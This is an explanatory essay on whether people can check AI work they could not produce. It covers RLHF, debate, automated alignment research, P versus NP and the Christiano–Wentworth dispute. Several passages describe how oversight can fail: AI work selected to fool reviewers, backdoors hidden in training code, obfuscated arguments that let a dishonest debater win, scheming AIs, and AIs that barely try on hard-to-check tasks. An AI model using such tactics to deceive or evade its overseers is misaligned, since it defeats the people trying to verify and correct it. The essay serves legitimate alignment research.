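# "Verification is easier than generation": the claim that people can check AI work they could not produce

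## What the claim says and why alignment plans depend on it

"Verification is easier than generation" is the claim that judging work usually takes less skill and effort than producing it. A shopper who could never build a smartphone can judge which of two phones is better by holding them, reading reviews and noticing how long the batteries last. The claim matters in AI safety because AI systems now produce work that the people responsible for them could not have done themselves, and several plans for keeping these systems safe assume that those people can still tell good work from bad.

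In this debate, generation means producing an answer, proof, program, plan or research result, and verification means judging whether it is any good. People also call verification "checking" or "evaluation", although "verification" suggests a definite test, such as a proof checker accepting or rejecting a proof, while "evaluation" suggests a judgement of quality. Much of the debate is about work for which no definite test exists.

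Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and a standard tool for it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs and say which they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. The raters only have to recognise a good answer, not write one, so RLHF depends on the claim. It becomes unreliable on tasks where the raters can't tell good answers from bad ones.

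Scalable oversight methods are meant to extend the range of AI work that people can judge. In recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants on tasks they can judge, use those assistants to help judge harder tasks, train new assistants on the harder tasks, and repeat. In debate, another such method, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

### The first dispute, April 2022

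In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (March 2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system capable and aligned enough to help align its successors. This was a more modest goal than solving alignment once and for all. In this approach, called automated alignment research, AI systems do much of the research on making AI safe and people judge the results. Leike thought people could judge them partly because of his own experience. He found it a lot easier to see that an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one, and he wondered how good the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would be, or the best of a million.

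When the proposal reached the forum LessWrong in April, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that it skipped the main difficulty, which is that selecting for research that looks promising to a human reviewer also selects for research that fools the reviewer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once someone optimises for it. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF and the founder of the Alignment Research Center, thought the size of the problem depended on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, he thought recognising good work was far easier than producing it, even without formal theorem statements. He thought the difference was small in fields where everything depends on complicated judgements. He put alignment somewhere in the middle, but said that even this was unclear.

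Another commenter put numbers on the worry by supposing that 2^200 possible texts of a given length are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and that 2^100 of those are correct. A system that picked at random among the promising ones would find a correct one with probability 2^-100, so it would need another 100 bits of selection for truth, which further selection for appearance could not supply. Christiano replied that this style of argument applies just as well to human authors, whose persuasive work is not almost all false. He thought it more useful to imagine delegating the research to sociopathic humans. He said that fooling the evaluator is obviously easier than doing good work if the evaluation is short, but that good work soon becomes easier if the evaluation is long and well-informed critics can point out flaws, though this depends on the kind of work.

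Christiano seems right that the counting argument settles little, since its figures are invented and neither people nor trained models draw proposals at random. But it does identify the question the plan has to answer, which is how true proposals get selected if reviewers can see only how a proposal looks.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's five examples

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. Items 28 to 31 are about whether people can check an AI. Yudkowsky argues that an AI smarter than people in some field searches options they don't, so they can't go through all the possibilities it examines (item 28). Its outputs act through a world that people only partly understand, so they can't tell from inspecting the outputs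 whether the consequences will be good (item 29). And an AI that understands its own situation can choose what it shows people, including any evidence of how smart it is, so they can't rely on watching its behaviour to find out what it wants to hide (item 31).

Item 30 is the one that conflicts with Leike's plan. Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" for an act large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people can't already perform the act, he argues, the AI's plan must rely on facts they don't know, so they can't use their own knowledge to trace all of its results. He adds that an AI whose plans they could trace completely would be much weaker than humans in that field. He concludes that people can't make any output powerful enough to save the world safe by checking it first.

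Christiano replied that month that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He took the outputs in question to include contributions to alignment research, and he said that practical experience of research and development points the other way in virtually every field. When a reader asked for examples, he gave five:

- **Computer science papers.** A mediocre theorist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one, even in areas that nobody has formalised yet. In machine learning the reader needs more than the paper, such as the code or an independent replication.
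- **Software.** Judging a program is easier than writing it, if the judge can use the program, get a clear explanation of it and have the programmer write good tests.
- **Physics.** Seeing that general relativity explains the known phenomena is much easier than inventing it.
- **Chips.** Anyone who can run experiments on a graphics processor or a quantum computer can tell that it works far more easily than they could build it. Christiano thought the same of judging a design and manufacturing process, with less first-hand experience to go on.
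- **Fuzzy fields.** Papers in philosophy, exercises in futurism and alignment ideas all seemed to him easier to evaluate than to generate, particularly if the author must supply a convincing justification.

Most of these examples are persuasive because people can try the thing out, whether by running the code, testing the chip or comparing the theory with observations. Yudkowsky was writing about outputs that nobody can try out first. The examples answer him only if people can test alignment research in pieces before they rely on it. Christiano said he had the least objective evidence for the fuzzy example, which is the closest to alignment.

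A reader then asked whether the claim still holds when the producer is trying to deceive. Christiano thought that someone trying to make hardware that people will find useful typically makes useful hardware. He said that making hardware that only seems useful is possible but seemed much harder, and that recognising a sound argument that exposes the fake is easier than building it. Wentworth had a different doubt about the examples. He thought that in most fields the hard part is knowing what to look at.

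### Leike's case, and what he concedes

Leike set out his own case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), using examples from five domains. For formal problems, he relied on the widespread belief among computer scientists that P and NP differ. He argued that sports and games need easy evaluation and hard generation, because a game is only worth watching if the audience can tell who is winning, and only worth playing competitively if the best players stand out. For consumer products, his main example was the smartphone. On employment, he argued that a company would gain little from judging an employee's work if that took as much effort as doing it. He called academic research notoriously difficult to evaluate, but noted that reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS spend a few hours on papers that took months to write and still agree far more often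 than chance would predict.

Some of these examples are better evidence than others. People designed sports to have a visible score, and spectators stop watching contests they can't follow, so the ease of judging popular games is weak evidence about tasks that nobody designed for an audience. The employment example shows only that managers get some signal about their employees' work. Leike also gave the counterexample of food supplements, whose buyers would need laboratory equipment to check what is in the bottle. Where regulation is weak, many supplements don't contain what their labels promise. He said explicitly that none of this implies that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to generate, though he thought it was strong evidence that it is.

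Leike conceded two exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a given squiggle is yours, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, while deciding whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. When he brought up signatures again in a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member pointed out that the opposite is true of digital signatures, which are very hard to produce without the secret key but which anybody can verify. The difference seems to depend on who holds the secret. In both of Leike's exceptions, the maker knows something that the checker doesn't, which makes the work easy to produce and hard to judge.

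The first of Leike's two caveats involves the same gap in knowledge. It concerns adversarial output, which is work that someone has made or selected to pass the check whether or not it is good. His hypothetical example is training code from a malicious AI. Whoever controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in the resulting model (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off), and a reviewer who has never heard of the trick will miss it. Leike expected adversarial work to be much harder to evaluate than honest work, though perhaps still easier to evaluate than to generate.

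The other caveat is about feedback from the real world. Programmers usually judge code by running it. If the code might contain a trojan, or something that breaks out of the sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it), they have to read it first, and Leike granted that rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide how an arbitrary program will behave. This concession is large because Christiano's software example assumed that the judge could use the program, and automated alignment research would give its reviewers untrusted code from a capable AI.

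### What the claim does in the plan

Leike's plan runs roughly as follows.

1. People train a model, with RLHF and similar methods, until it is useful for alignment research and behaves well enough to work with.
2. The model generates proposals, code and experiments in far greater quantity than the researchers could.
3. People judge this output, with AI assistants pointing out flaws, and discard whatever they can't rigorously evaluate.
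4. Their verdicts become rewards in further training, so the model learns to produce more of what they approved.
5. The surviving research shapes the next generation of AI systems, which go on to do harder research.

Human judgement therefore both filters the research and provides a training signal for the model that produces it. To be a useful filter, it must reject almost all the bad ideas when they far outnumber the good ones. Suppose the model produces a million ideas, of which 1,000 are good, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. They accept 900 good ideas and 9,990 bad ones. If they instead accept one good idea in ten and one bad idea in 100,000, they get 100 good ideas and about ten bad ones. Leike similarly wrote in the April thread that precision (the share of accepted work that is good) matters much more than recall (the share of good work that gets accepted).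 With more computing power, the model can generate more good ideas to replace those that strict reviewers reject.

The training signal is harder to protect. The arithmetic above assumes that the reviewers' error rate stays constant, but once their verdicts become rewards, a model that happens to make a kind of mistake they overlook is rewarded for repeating it. This is a mechanical version of Wentworth's objection. One commenter in April suggested avoiding the problem by training the model only to imitate existing alignment research. Such a model would be under no new pressure to fool anyone, so the plan would depend much less on the claim.

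Mistakes here could also be worse than in ordinary research. Leike acknowledged that alignment research written by AI would inform how people build the next systems, so an AI could use it to try to gain power over humans.

OpenAI adopted the plan anyway. In July 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team gave itself four years to work out how to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the problem (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, AXRP podcast, 2023). Leike later pursued the same aim at the AI company Anthropic. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith borrowed Leike's term for his own goal of safely automating the work at or above the level of top human experts. He proposed automating conceptual research last, with help from the other automated research.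 Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) traces most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to the claim that verification is easier than generation. Wentworth wrote that delegating alignment to AI "makes total sense" if checking is generally easy, but he doesn't believe it is.

### The strong version and the weak version

People often mean different things by the claim, and Leike separated two versions in the April thread. On the strong version, unaided people can tell all the good alignment proposals from the bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If that were true, he said, ordinary RLHF should in principle be enough to align the first automated researcher. Leike thought the strong version unlikely but did not rule it out for the first systems that can do useful alignment research. Something close to it does hold in theorem proving. His December essay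 describes a theorem-proving AI whose proofs must pass a mechanical checker, which accepts only correct ones, whatever the AI intends.

Leike defends the weak version of the claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at generating them. In December he worded it slightly differently, as an advantage that assisted humans have over "similarly smart AI generators". Recursive reward modelling needs this second form, because the work under review comes from an AI about as capable as the assistants. Both wordings are comparisons, so they could be true even if reviewers let many bad proposals through, whereas the strong version requires that none get through.

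Leike's rule of discarding whatever people can't evaluate is meant to cover that gap. He tested it on a scenario in which an AI that predicts biological processes superbly, but can't explain its predictions, designs a drug. Even with an equally capable assistant, people can't tell whether the drug is safe without trials, and trials would miss side effects that take many years to appear. Assisted evaluation therefore has no advantage over generation here, and the weak version fails too. For work that rests on an intuition the AI can't back up, Leike's answer was that the assistant can at least point out the missing evidence, and people should then discard the work, even though it may be good. He accepted that this could be a substantial loss, and that without some other technique people would have to do such tasks themselves.

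## The comparison with P versus NP, and what debate adds

Leike's formal example for the claim is that P and NP probably differ, and it is the only one of his examples with exact definitions. P and NP are classes of yes-or-no problems, such as "Is this number prime?", whose inputs can be any size. A problem is in P if some algorithm always answers it correctly in polynomial time, a rough stand-in for "quickly". Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n^2 or n^3.

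A problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker that takes the input together with a proposed proof and behaves as follows:

- When the answer is yes, at least one proof of polynomial length makes the checker accept.
- When the answer is no, the checker rejects every proposed proof.

So the definition of NP guarantees a quick check only for "yes" answers, and only when someone supplies the proof. It doesn't guarantee a quick way to find that proof, or a short proof of a "no". Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the proof and quickly work out the answer itself. The open question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

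The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity. Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But to check a given list of 300 names, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs. If no such group exists, it is far from obvious what evidence anyone could provide to prove it. The general version of this problem is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

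Theorem proving also fits the definition if the question is whether a statement has a formal proof below a given length. Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that if P = NP, a computer could efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof isn't too long.

### Factoring in both directions

Someone who factors 8051 by trial division tries the primes in order and succeeds at the 23rd, 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. For a number with hundreds of digits, trial division is impractical, but a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second. The RSA encryption system depends on this difference. Better methods than trial division exist, and AI is improving them. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that the agents had found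 a cheaper way to factor old 1,024-bit keys. Keys of 2,048 bits and more were still secure.

A small change to the task makes checking harder than generating. A computer can quickly generate a number that is the product of exactly two large primes by finding the primes and multiplying them. Recognising such a number is hard, because nobody has published a fast way to do it without factoring the number. Checking becomes easy if whoever made the number also provides the two primes. Leike's example of the encrypted dog picture works the same way, with the secret key in place of the primes.

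Factoring is also weaker evidence about NP than its fame suggests. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, so a fast factoring method could exist even if P ≠ NP.

### Wentworth's objection and the replies

In December 2022 Wentworth argued that people conclude much more from the comparison with P and NP than it supports. By definition, NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. Proving P ≠ NP would therefore show that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check, but not how common easily checked problems are.

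His counterexample was the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. Generating one is trivial, since a program that prints a single word and ends will do. But verification is impossible in general, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Several people replied that the example compares writing one program with checking all programs. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't make any particular program hard to judge. For example, a program with no loops or recursive calls clearly halts. One commenter suggested that, for a fair comparison, the generation task should be to produce every program that halts, which is also impossible.

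Christiano replied that a checker can refuse hard cases. He compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but whoever asked for it can say "make it taller". In the same way, someone who asks for a program that halts can send back any program whose behaviour isn't obvious. A stricter version is to demand a formal proof that each program halts, which can be checked mechanically even though no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

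Another commenter defended the mathematics by pointing out that P and NP classify problems, and that people can choose what form a proof takes for any given problem. Checking never has to be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the proof and run any method that solves the problem. If P ≠ NP, checking is far easier than solving for some problems. This is correct, but it assumes that the checker can run the solver's method, which a person reviewing the work of a more capable AI can't do.

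These replies answer the halting example fairly well. Programmers who want others to trust their code write it so that its behaviour is easy to see, and people can demand the same of an AI. But the replies don't show that the AI can always comply. For some of the work people want, it may only be able to produce a version they can't check. Christiano didn't rely much on the mathematics. He thought most people believe the claim because of everyday experience, such as finding it easier to review papers than to write them.

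Wentworth answered that reviewing is easier only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. He also thought that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. Christiano agreed about arbitrary software, but said that verifying a *correct claim* that a program has a particular security hole is quite easy. He had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly miss flaws that are hard to recognise, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare.

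### Why "no hidden flaw" is harder to check

Verifying that a plan has a particular flaw is a different problem from verifying that it has none. In complexity theory, a problem is in co-NP if its "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. "Is this plan free of hidden flaws?" resembles a co-NP problem, because one flaw proves that the answer is no, while a "yes" may have no short proof.

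Suppose a control panel has 100 switches, and an engineer claims that no combination of settings will start a fire. If the claim is false, a critic can prove it by naming one bad combination, which anyone with the wiring diagram can check. If the claim is true, the obvious way to confirm it is to check all 2^100 combinations. Some wiring diagrams allow a shorter proof, but most experts believe that no form of short proof covers every case. Formally, this is the conjecture that NP ≠ co-NP, which would imply P ≠ NP.

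Commenters on Wentworth's post applied this to AI. One wrote that checking a plan for a hidden, world-ending message is closer to co-NP than to NP. Another questioned Christiano's reliance on critics, arguing that if an AI reports problems one at a time and people fix each one, each report may be easy to verify, but the process never gives people a reason to believe that no problems remain. That objection seems right, though limited. A critic's silence is evidence of safety only if the critic would probably have found and reported any flaw.

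### What debate adds in theory

Debate is meant to make that silence informative by giving one AI a reason to find every flaw in what the other says. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The debaters take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the more truthful and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater recommends Bali, the other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess the passport problem but doesn't have to think of it. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

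The paper's main theoretical result uses PSPACE, a class of problems that includes all of NP and co-NP. PSPACE consists of the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is whether one player can force a win from a given position in Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

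A single written proof that a Hex player can force a win might have to cover every possible reply, every reply to the next move and so on, which soon becomes too much to read. Debate avoids writing it all down:

1. One debater claims that the player can force a win, and the other denies it.
2. The first debater plays that side and the second plays the opponent, so the second can steer the game wherever the claim looks weakest.
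3. When the board is full, the judge looks at which player has connected their sides.

On an 11-by-11 board this takes at most 121 moves. If both debaters play perfectly, the one who told the truth about the position wins, even if the judge can't play Hex well. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE in the same way, by watching a debate with optimal play. A judge who reads one argument with no opponent can decide only problems in NP.

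This result addresses the co-NP difficulty. The judge of a debate about the control panel asks the critic for a bad combination, and if a perfect critic can't name one, none exists. But perfect play is a very strong assumption. Finding the best move on a large Hex board may take longer than any computer could run, and the critic might have to search all 2^100 combinations. The theorem shows how much a weak judge could learn from debaters with unlimited computing power, which real AI systems don't have.

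### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Beth Barnes and Christiano described how those limits can let a dishonest debater win. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which every step looks plausible and neither debater can find the step that fails. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge a flaw in the argument.

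Suppose, for example, that the dishonest debater claims a 2,048-bit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret 1,024-bit primes. The honest debater knows that the claim is false, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater argues that a number is prime if no whole number from 2 up to its square root divides it, then splits that range in half and asserts that neither half contains a factor. One of these two assertions is false, but neither debater knows which.

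The honest debater has to challenge one half, and the dishonest debater splits that half again. After about 1,000 splits a single candidate remains, and the judge does the division. Unless the honest debater has guessed correctly at practically every split, the candidate doesn't divide the number and the dishonest debater appears to have been right. The dishonest debater can do this without knowing where the flaw is, as long as it knows its opponent won't find it.

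A judge who knew about the quick tests could settle this case without any debate. The example is a model for subjects in which the judge can't follow the honest debater's reasons for doubt. If the judge accepts any argument that nobody can refute, false conclusions get through, but rejecting every such argument also throws out true conclusions, because a correct argument of the same length would look identical.

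Leike wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that an AI doing research needn't report every flaw it knows of, as long as people have some other way to find them. His rule that people should discard whatever they can't evaluate protects them from obfuscated arguments if they recognise when they haven't really checked something. They lose little by following it if an AI can make most of its useful discoveries in a checkable form, but they lose a great deal if the most important claims, such as "this system is safe to deploy", are supported only by long arguments.

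### Two attempts to repair debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. The debates are about questions that someone could answer by following a polynomial number of steps, some of which require human judgement. One debater sets out the results of the steps, the other points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the simplest version, the human makes only a fixed number of judgements, however many steps there are.

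The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has exponentially more computing time. Obfuscation fails because the honest debater can carry out every step and see where the two results first differ. But this works only if the procedure is short enough to carry out. The argument by splitting ranges doesn't qualify, because running it in full would require testing around 2^1024 candidates. An AI's intuition about which research idea is promising may not qualify either, if nobody can write the intuition down as a procedure.

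The same three researchers addressed obfuscated arguments more directly in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches one a human can judge.

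The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the flaw. In the prime-number example, it can give each half of the range a 50% chance of containing no factor. The prover no longer benefits from being unable to tell which half contains the factor, because that now prevents it from reliably saying whether either estimate is too high or too low.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win this game with computing power comparable to its opponent's. The main condition is that a true claim has a *stable* argument, in which small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. The argument by splitting ranges is very unstable, because a single factor anywhere among the candidates overturns it. An honest prover would have to argue that a number is prime in some other way, and mathematicians have short, checkable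 proofs of this kind. Nobody knows whether claims about the safety of an AI system usually have stable arguments.

Both theorems also assume that the human judges the final, small question correctly and that training produces debaters who play the winning strategies. Mathematics can't settle whether these assumptions hold, so they have to be tested in experiments.

### Where P versus NP stands

As of early December 2026, nobody has published a proof that P and NP are equal or that they differ, though Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, described speculation that AI companies are holding back important results.

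AI systems have, however, proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1970s conjecture named after the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It concerns formulas computed by algebraic circuits, which can only add and multiply and can reuse earlier results. Roughly, VP contains the families of formulas that small algebraic circuits can compute, and VNP contains those that equal a very large sum of formulas in VP.

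The standard example compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. The determinant adds and subtracts products of these numbers, and small circuits can compute it. The permanent adds the same products without minus signs. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof shows circuits for the permanent of an n-by-n grid must have size at least about 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0, which eventually exceeds every polynomial. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

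This doesn't prove P ≠ NP, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers. A program can manipulate the individual digits of a number in ways that a circuit limited to adding and multiplying can't. Fortnow still considers P versus NP far out of reach "for man or machine". But Basu and Sabin quote Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, as saying that he feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far. The VP result raised his confidence that P ≠ NP only from 95% to 96%.

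His confidence had been at 97% until October, when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. It stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some fixed c > 0. For any such c, OpenAI's algorithm needs fewer steps than this once n is large enough, though it still takes more than polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that the method doesn't improve on existing algorithms for some other well-known NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. So for 3-SAT, the gap between finding a solution and checking one is smaller than many experts had assumed, but it hasn't closed.

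Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle the claim about human checkers. It would mean that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, but those might be inputs nobody cares about. Fortnow points out that software could handle the problems people actually have well even if P ≠ NP, and that if P = NP, the algorithm could still be too slow to use. The new 3-SAT algorithm shows how far a theorem can be from practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version achieving the main bound is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

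Polynomial time is also a poor measure of what people can check, since a computer can quickly check a proof of ten million lines that no reviewer could read with care. P versus NP compares finding with checking for the same kind of machine, while Leike's plan has people checking the work of AI systems that may be more capable than they are. Most importantly, to treat alignment research as an NP problem, someone would have to write down a checker that accepts good research when it comes with the right supporting argument and rejects bad research whatever the argument. Nobody has done this, and the dispute between Christiano and Wentworth is largely about how well human judgement can substitute for such a checker.

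## Whether "easier to check" is enough: objections and replies

Checking work can be easier than producing it even when nobody can check it well enough. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 alignment proposals, of which 10 are good, and a reviewer would need years to think of one good proposal. Checking is clearly easier for this reviewer. But if the reviewer passes 90% of the good proposals and 5% of the bad ones, 9 good proposals and about 50 bad ones are accepted. Only about 15% of the accepted proposals are good, compared with 1% of all the proposals.

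A better supply of proposals would help. If half of the 1,000 were good, the same reviewer would accept 450 good ones and 25 bad ones, so about 95% of the accepted proposals would be good. Stricter checking would help too. With the original mix, a reviewer who passed only 0.1% of the bad proposals would accept 9 good ones and about one bad one, so about 90% of the accepted proposals would be good.

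Having several people check each proposal can cut the share of bad proposals that pass from 5% to 0.1%, but only if the reviewers rarely miss the same flaws. If their mistakes are independent, two reviewers let through 0.25% of the bad proposals and three let through about 0.01%. Now suppose that 10 of the 50 bad proposals that got past the first reviewer contain a kind of flaw that nobody in the field knows about. Two more reviewers will catch nearly all of the other 40 and pass these 10. About 7 good proposals survive all three reviews, so more than half of the proposals that remain are bad. Adding more reviewers with the same training wouldn't help, because they would pass the same 10.

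How much this matters depends on what people do with the proposals they accept. A 15% success rate would be excellent if they then ran a cheap experiment on each one, but disastrous if they used one to build a powerful AI.

### Faults the checker doesn't know to look for

Wentworth thinks that shared blind spots like this are normal. In his 2024 post about his disagreement with Christiano, he used the goods in his own house as examples, including his keyboard, chair, refrigerator and plastic food boxes. He expected that if he picked one at random and researched it in depth, it would usually be bad in some way he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have no reason to fix them.

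Wentworth and Christiano had already argued about portable air conditioners with a single hose. These machines cool a room by blowing hot air out of the window, which draws warm air in from outside. A buyer who feels the cold air from the machine may never think about the warm air leaking in elsewhere. The two men disagreed about how bad the machines are, and then about whether the machines' energy ratings were any good.

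Wentworth expects the same of alignment research that people delegate to AI. They don't fully understand what they want or what to pay attention to, so they will get research with faults they never thought to check for.

By 2024 Christiano was working for the US government and had withdrawn from public debate about AI safety, so other people answered for him. One reader objected that Wentworth had attacked the claim that verification is *easy*, when the actual claim is that it is *easier than generation*. Hidden faults in a refrigerator count against the actual claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch is easier than noticing the faults. Another reader said Wentworth's summary misrepresented Christiano, who doesn't think checking is generally easy, and cited the care Christiano takes over hiring because it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job.

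They are right about what the claim says, and the household goods support it, because few people would be better off making their own chairs. But the 1,000 proposals show that a plan can need more than verification being easier than generation. Wentworth also said that his argument doesn't require most properties to be hard to check. If people's survival depends on even one property of an AI system that they can't check, they can't safely delegate the work of aligning it. His candidates for such a property were whether the system is strategically deceiving people, whether it builds another AI, and whether its concepts of "human" and "dead" carry over to new situations as ours do.

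A defender of Christiano replied that people can detect some forms of deception. Developers who catch the simple forms learn how prone their training methods are to producing deceptive AIs, and can stop until they understand the problem better. That is a reasonable answer for developers willing to stop. The defender accepted that for those committed to building powerful AI anyway, what matters is the chance that it has some fatal property they can't find.

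Another participant thought that whether checking is easier than producing depends on the scale of the question. A programmer can review a finished feature much faster than write it, but can't tell from the code alone whether it was the right feature to build, or from the project plan whether the company is going in the right direction. Similarly, in alignment research, a reviewer can confirm that an experiment's code runs correctly and still not know whether the experiment measures anything that matters.

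### Work selected for looking good

Manufacturers mostly leave hidden faults in place through neglect, but training an AI on people's approval pushes it to produce work whose faults they don't see. The counting argument from the April 2022 thread on *A minimal viable product for alignment* was meant to show how large this problem is. If 2^200 proposals are persuasive and only 2^100 are correct, the reviewer needs another 100 bits of selection to find a correct one, where each bit halves the number of candidates.

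Another commenter added that fewer proposals would persuade someone who spent longer reviewing them. The commenter's made-up figures were 2^300 persuasive proposals for a quick judgement during training, 2^250 if Christiano thought about a proposal for a day, 2^200 for a month and 2^150 for five years. Even the five-year review would be 50 bits short. Wentworth made the same argument without numbers. He argued that requiring a proposal to be good as well as persuasive adds a complicated condition, and that any such condition exponentially shrinks a huge space of possible documents, whether or not the reviewer has help.

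Christiano pointed out that this would apply equally to human authors. He also objected that the argument hardly depends on how good the reviewer is, since it implies that evaluation is no easier than generation until the reviewer is almost perfect. He thought that implication was obviously wrong, and Wentworth agreed that this was a crux of their disagreement.

Wentworth answered that human authors can observe their own thinking, so they can trust a conclusion because of how they reached it. They can also show their reasoning to other people, who know that a whole train of thought is harder to invent than a conclusion. He expected an AI to think so differently from people that it might find it easier to make up a readable line of reasoning than to actually reason that way.

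This argument is better than the counting one because it concerns how an AI produces its proposals, which depends partly on what its training rewards. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt blamed the misalignment of AIs at the time mainly on how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. He also found that the AIs seemed to barely try on the hardest-to-check tasks, such as conceptual writing.

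Christiano's remaining defence was long evaluation with well-informed critics. Leike (2024) expressed a similar hope in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for AI critics that point out bugs in code. But as with the control panel, confirming one flaw doesn't rule out others. The 2022 thread contains a good example from cryptography.

Christiano had said that recognising a good encryption system is plainly easier than inventing one. A commenter replied with the example of AES, a cipher widely considered secure. Researchers had to discover the kinds of attack such a cipher must resist before anyone could judge it. The commenter guessed that designing AES took about a tenth as much effort as learning to recognise good ciphers, and noted that even then nobody knew how to prove it secure. If someone did work out how to recognise a secure cipher, inventing one might be trivial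 by comparison.

The example also shows that people can get useful evidence without a proof. They trusted AES because many skilled attackers had tried to break it and failed. Those attackers worked independently and wanted to succeed, and people could have replaced the cipher if one of them had broken it. Alignment research may lack each of these advantages.

### Few safe chances to learn from mistakes

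Some defenders of automated alignment think the difficulty of checking hardly matters to the decision to delegate. Suppose people have AIs twice as smart as themselves and must align AIs four times as smart. If the first AIs are misaligned, more research by humans alone is unlikely to save people, and if the first AIs are aligned, their help can only improve people's chances.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt the second half of this argument. All four work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped to invent debate. They assume that the first AIs used as researchers aren't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. Each generation of AIs then helps people assess how likely the next is to scheme. Bowkis and colleagues worry about an assessment that is wrong but convincing, because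 if the research fails in an obvious way, people at least know not to go ahead.

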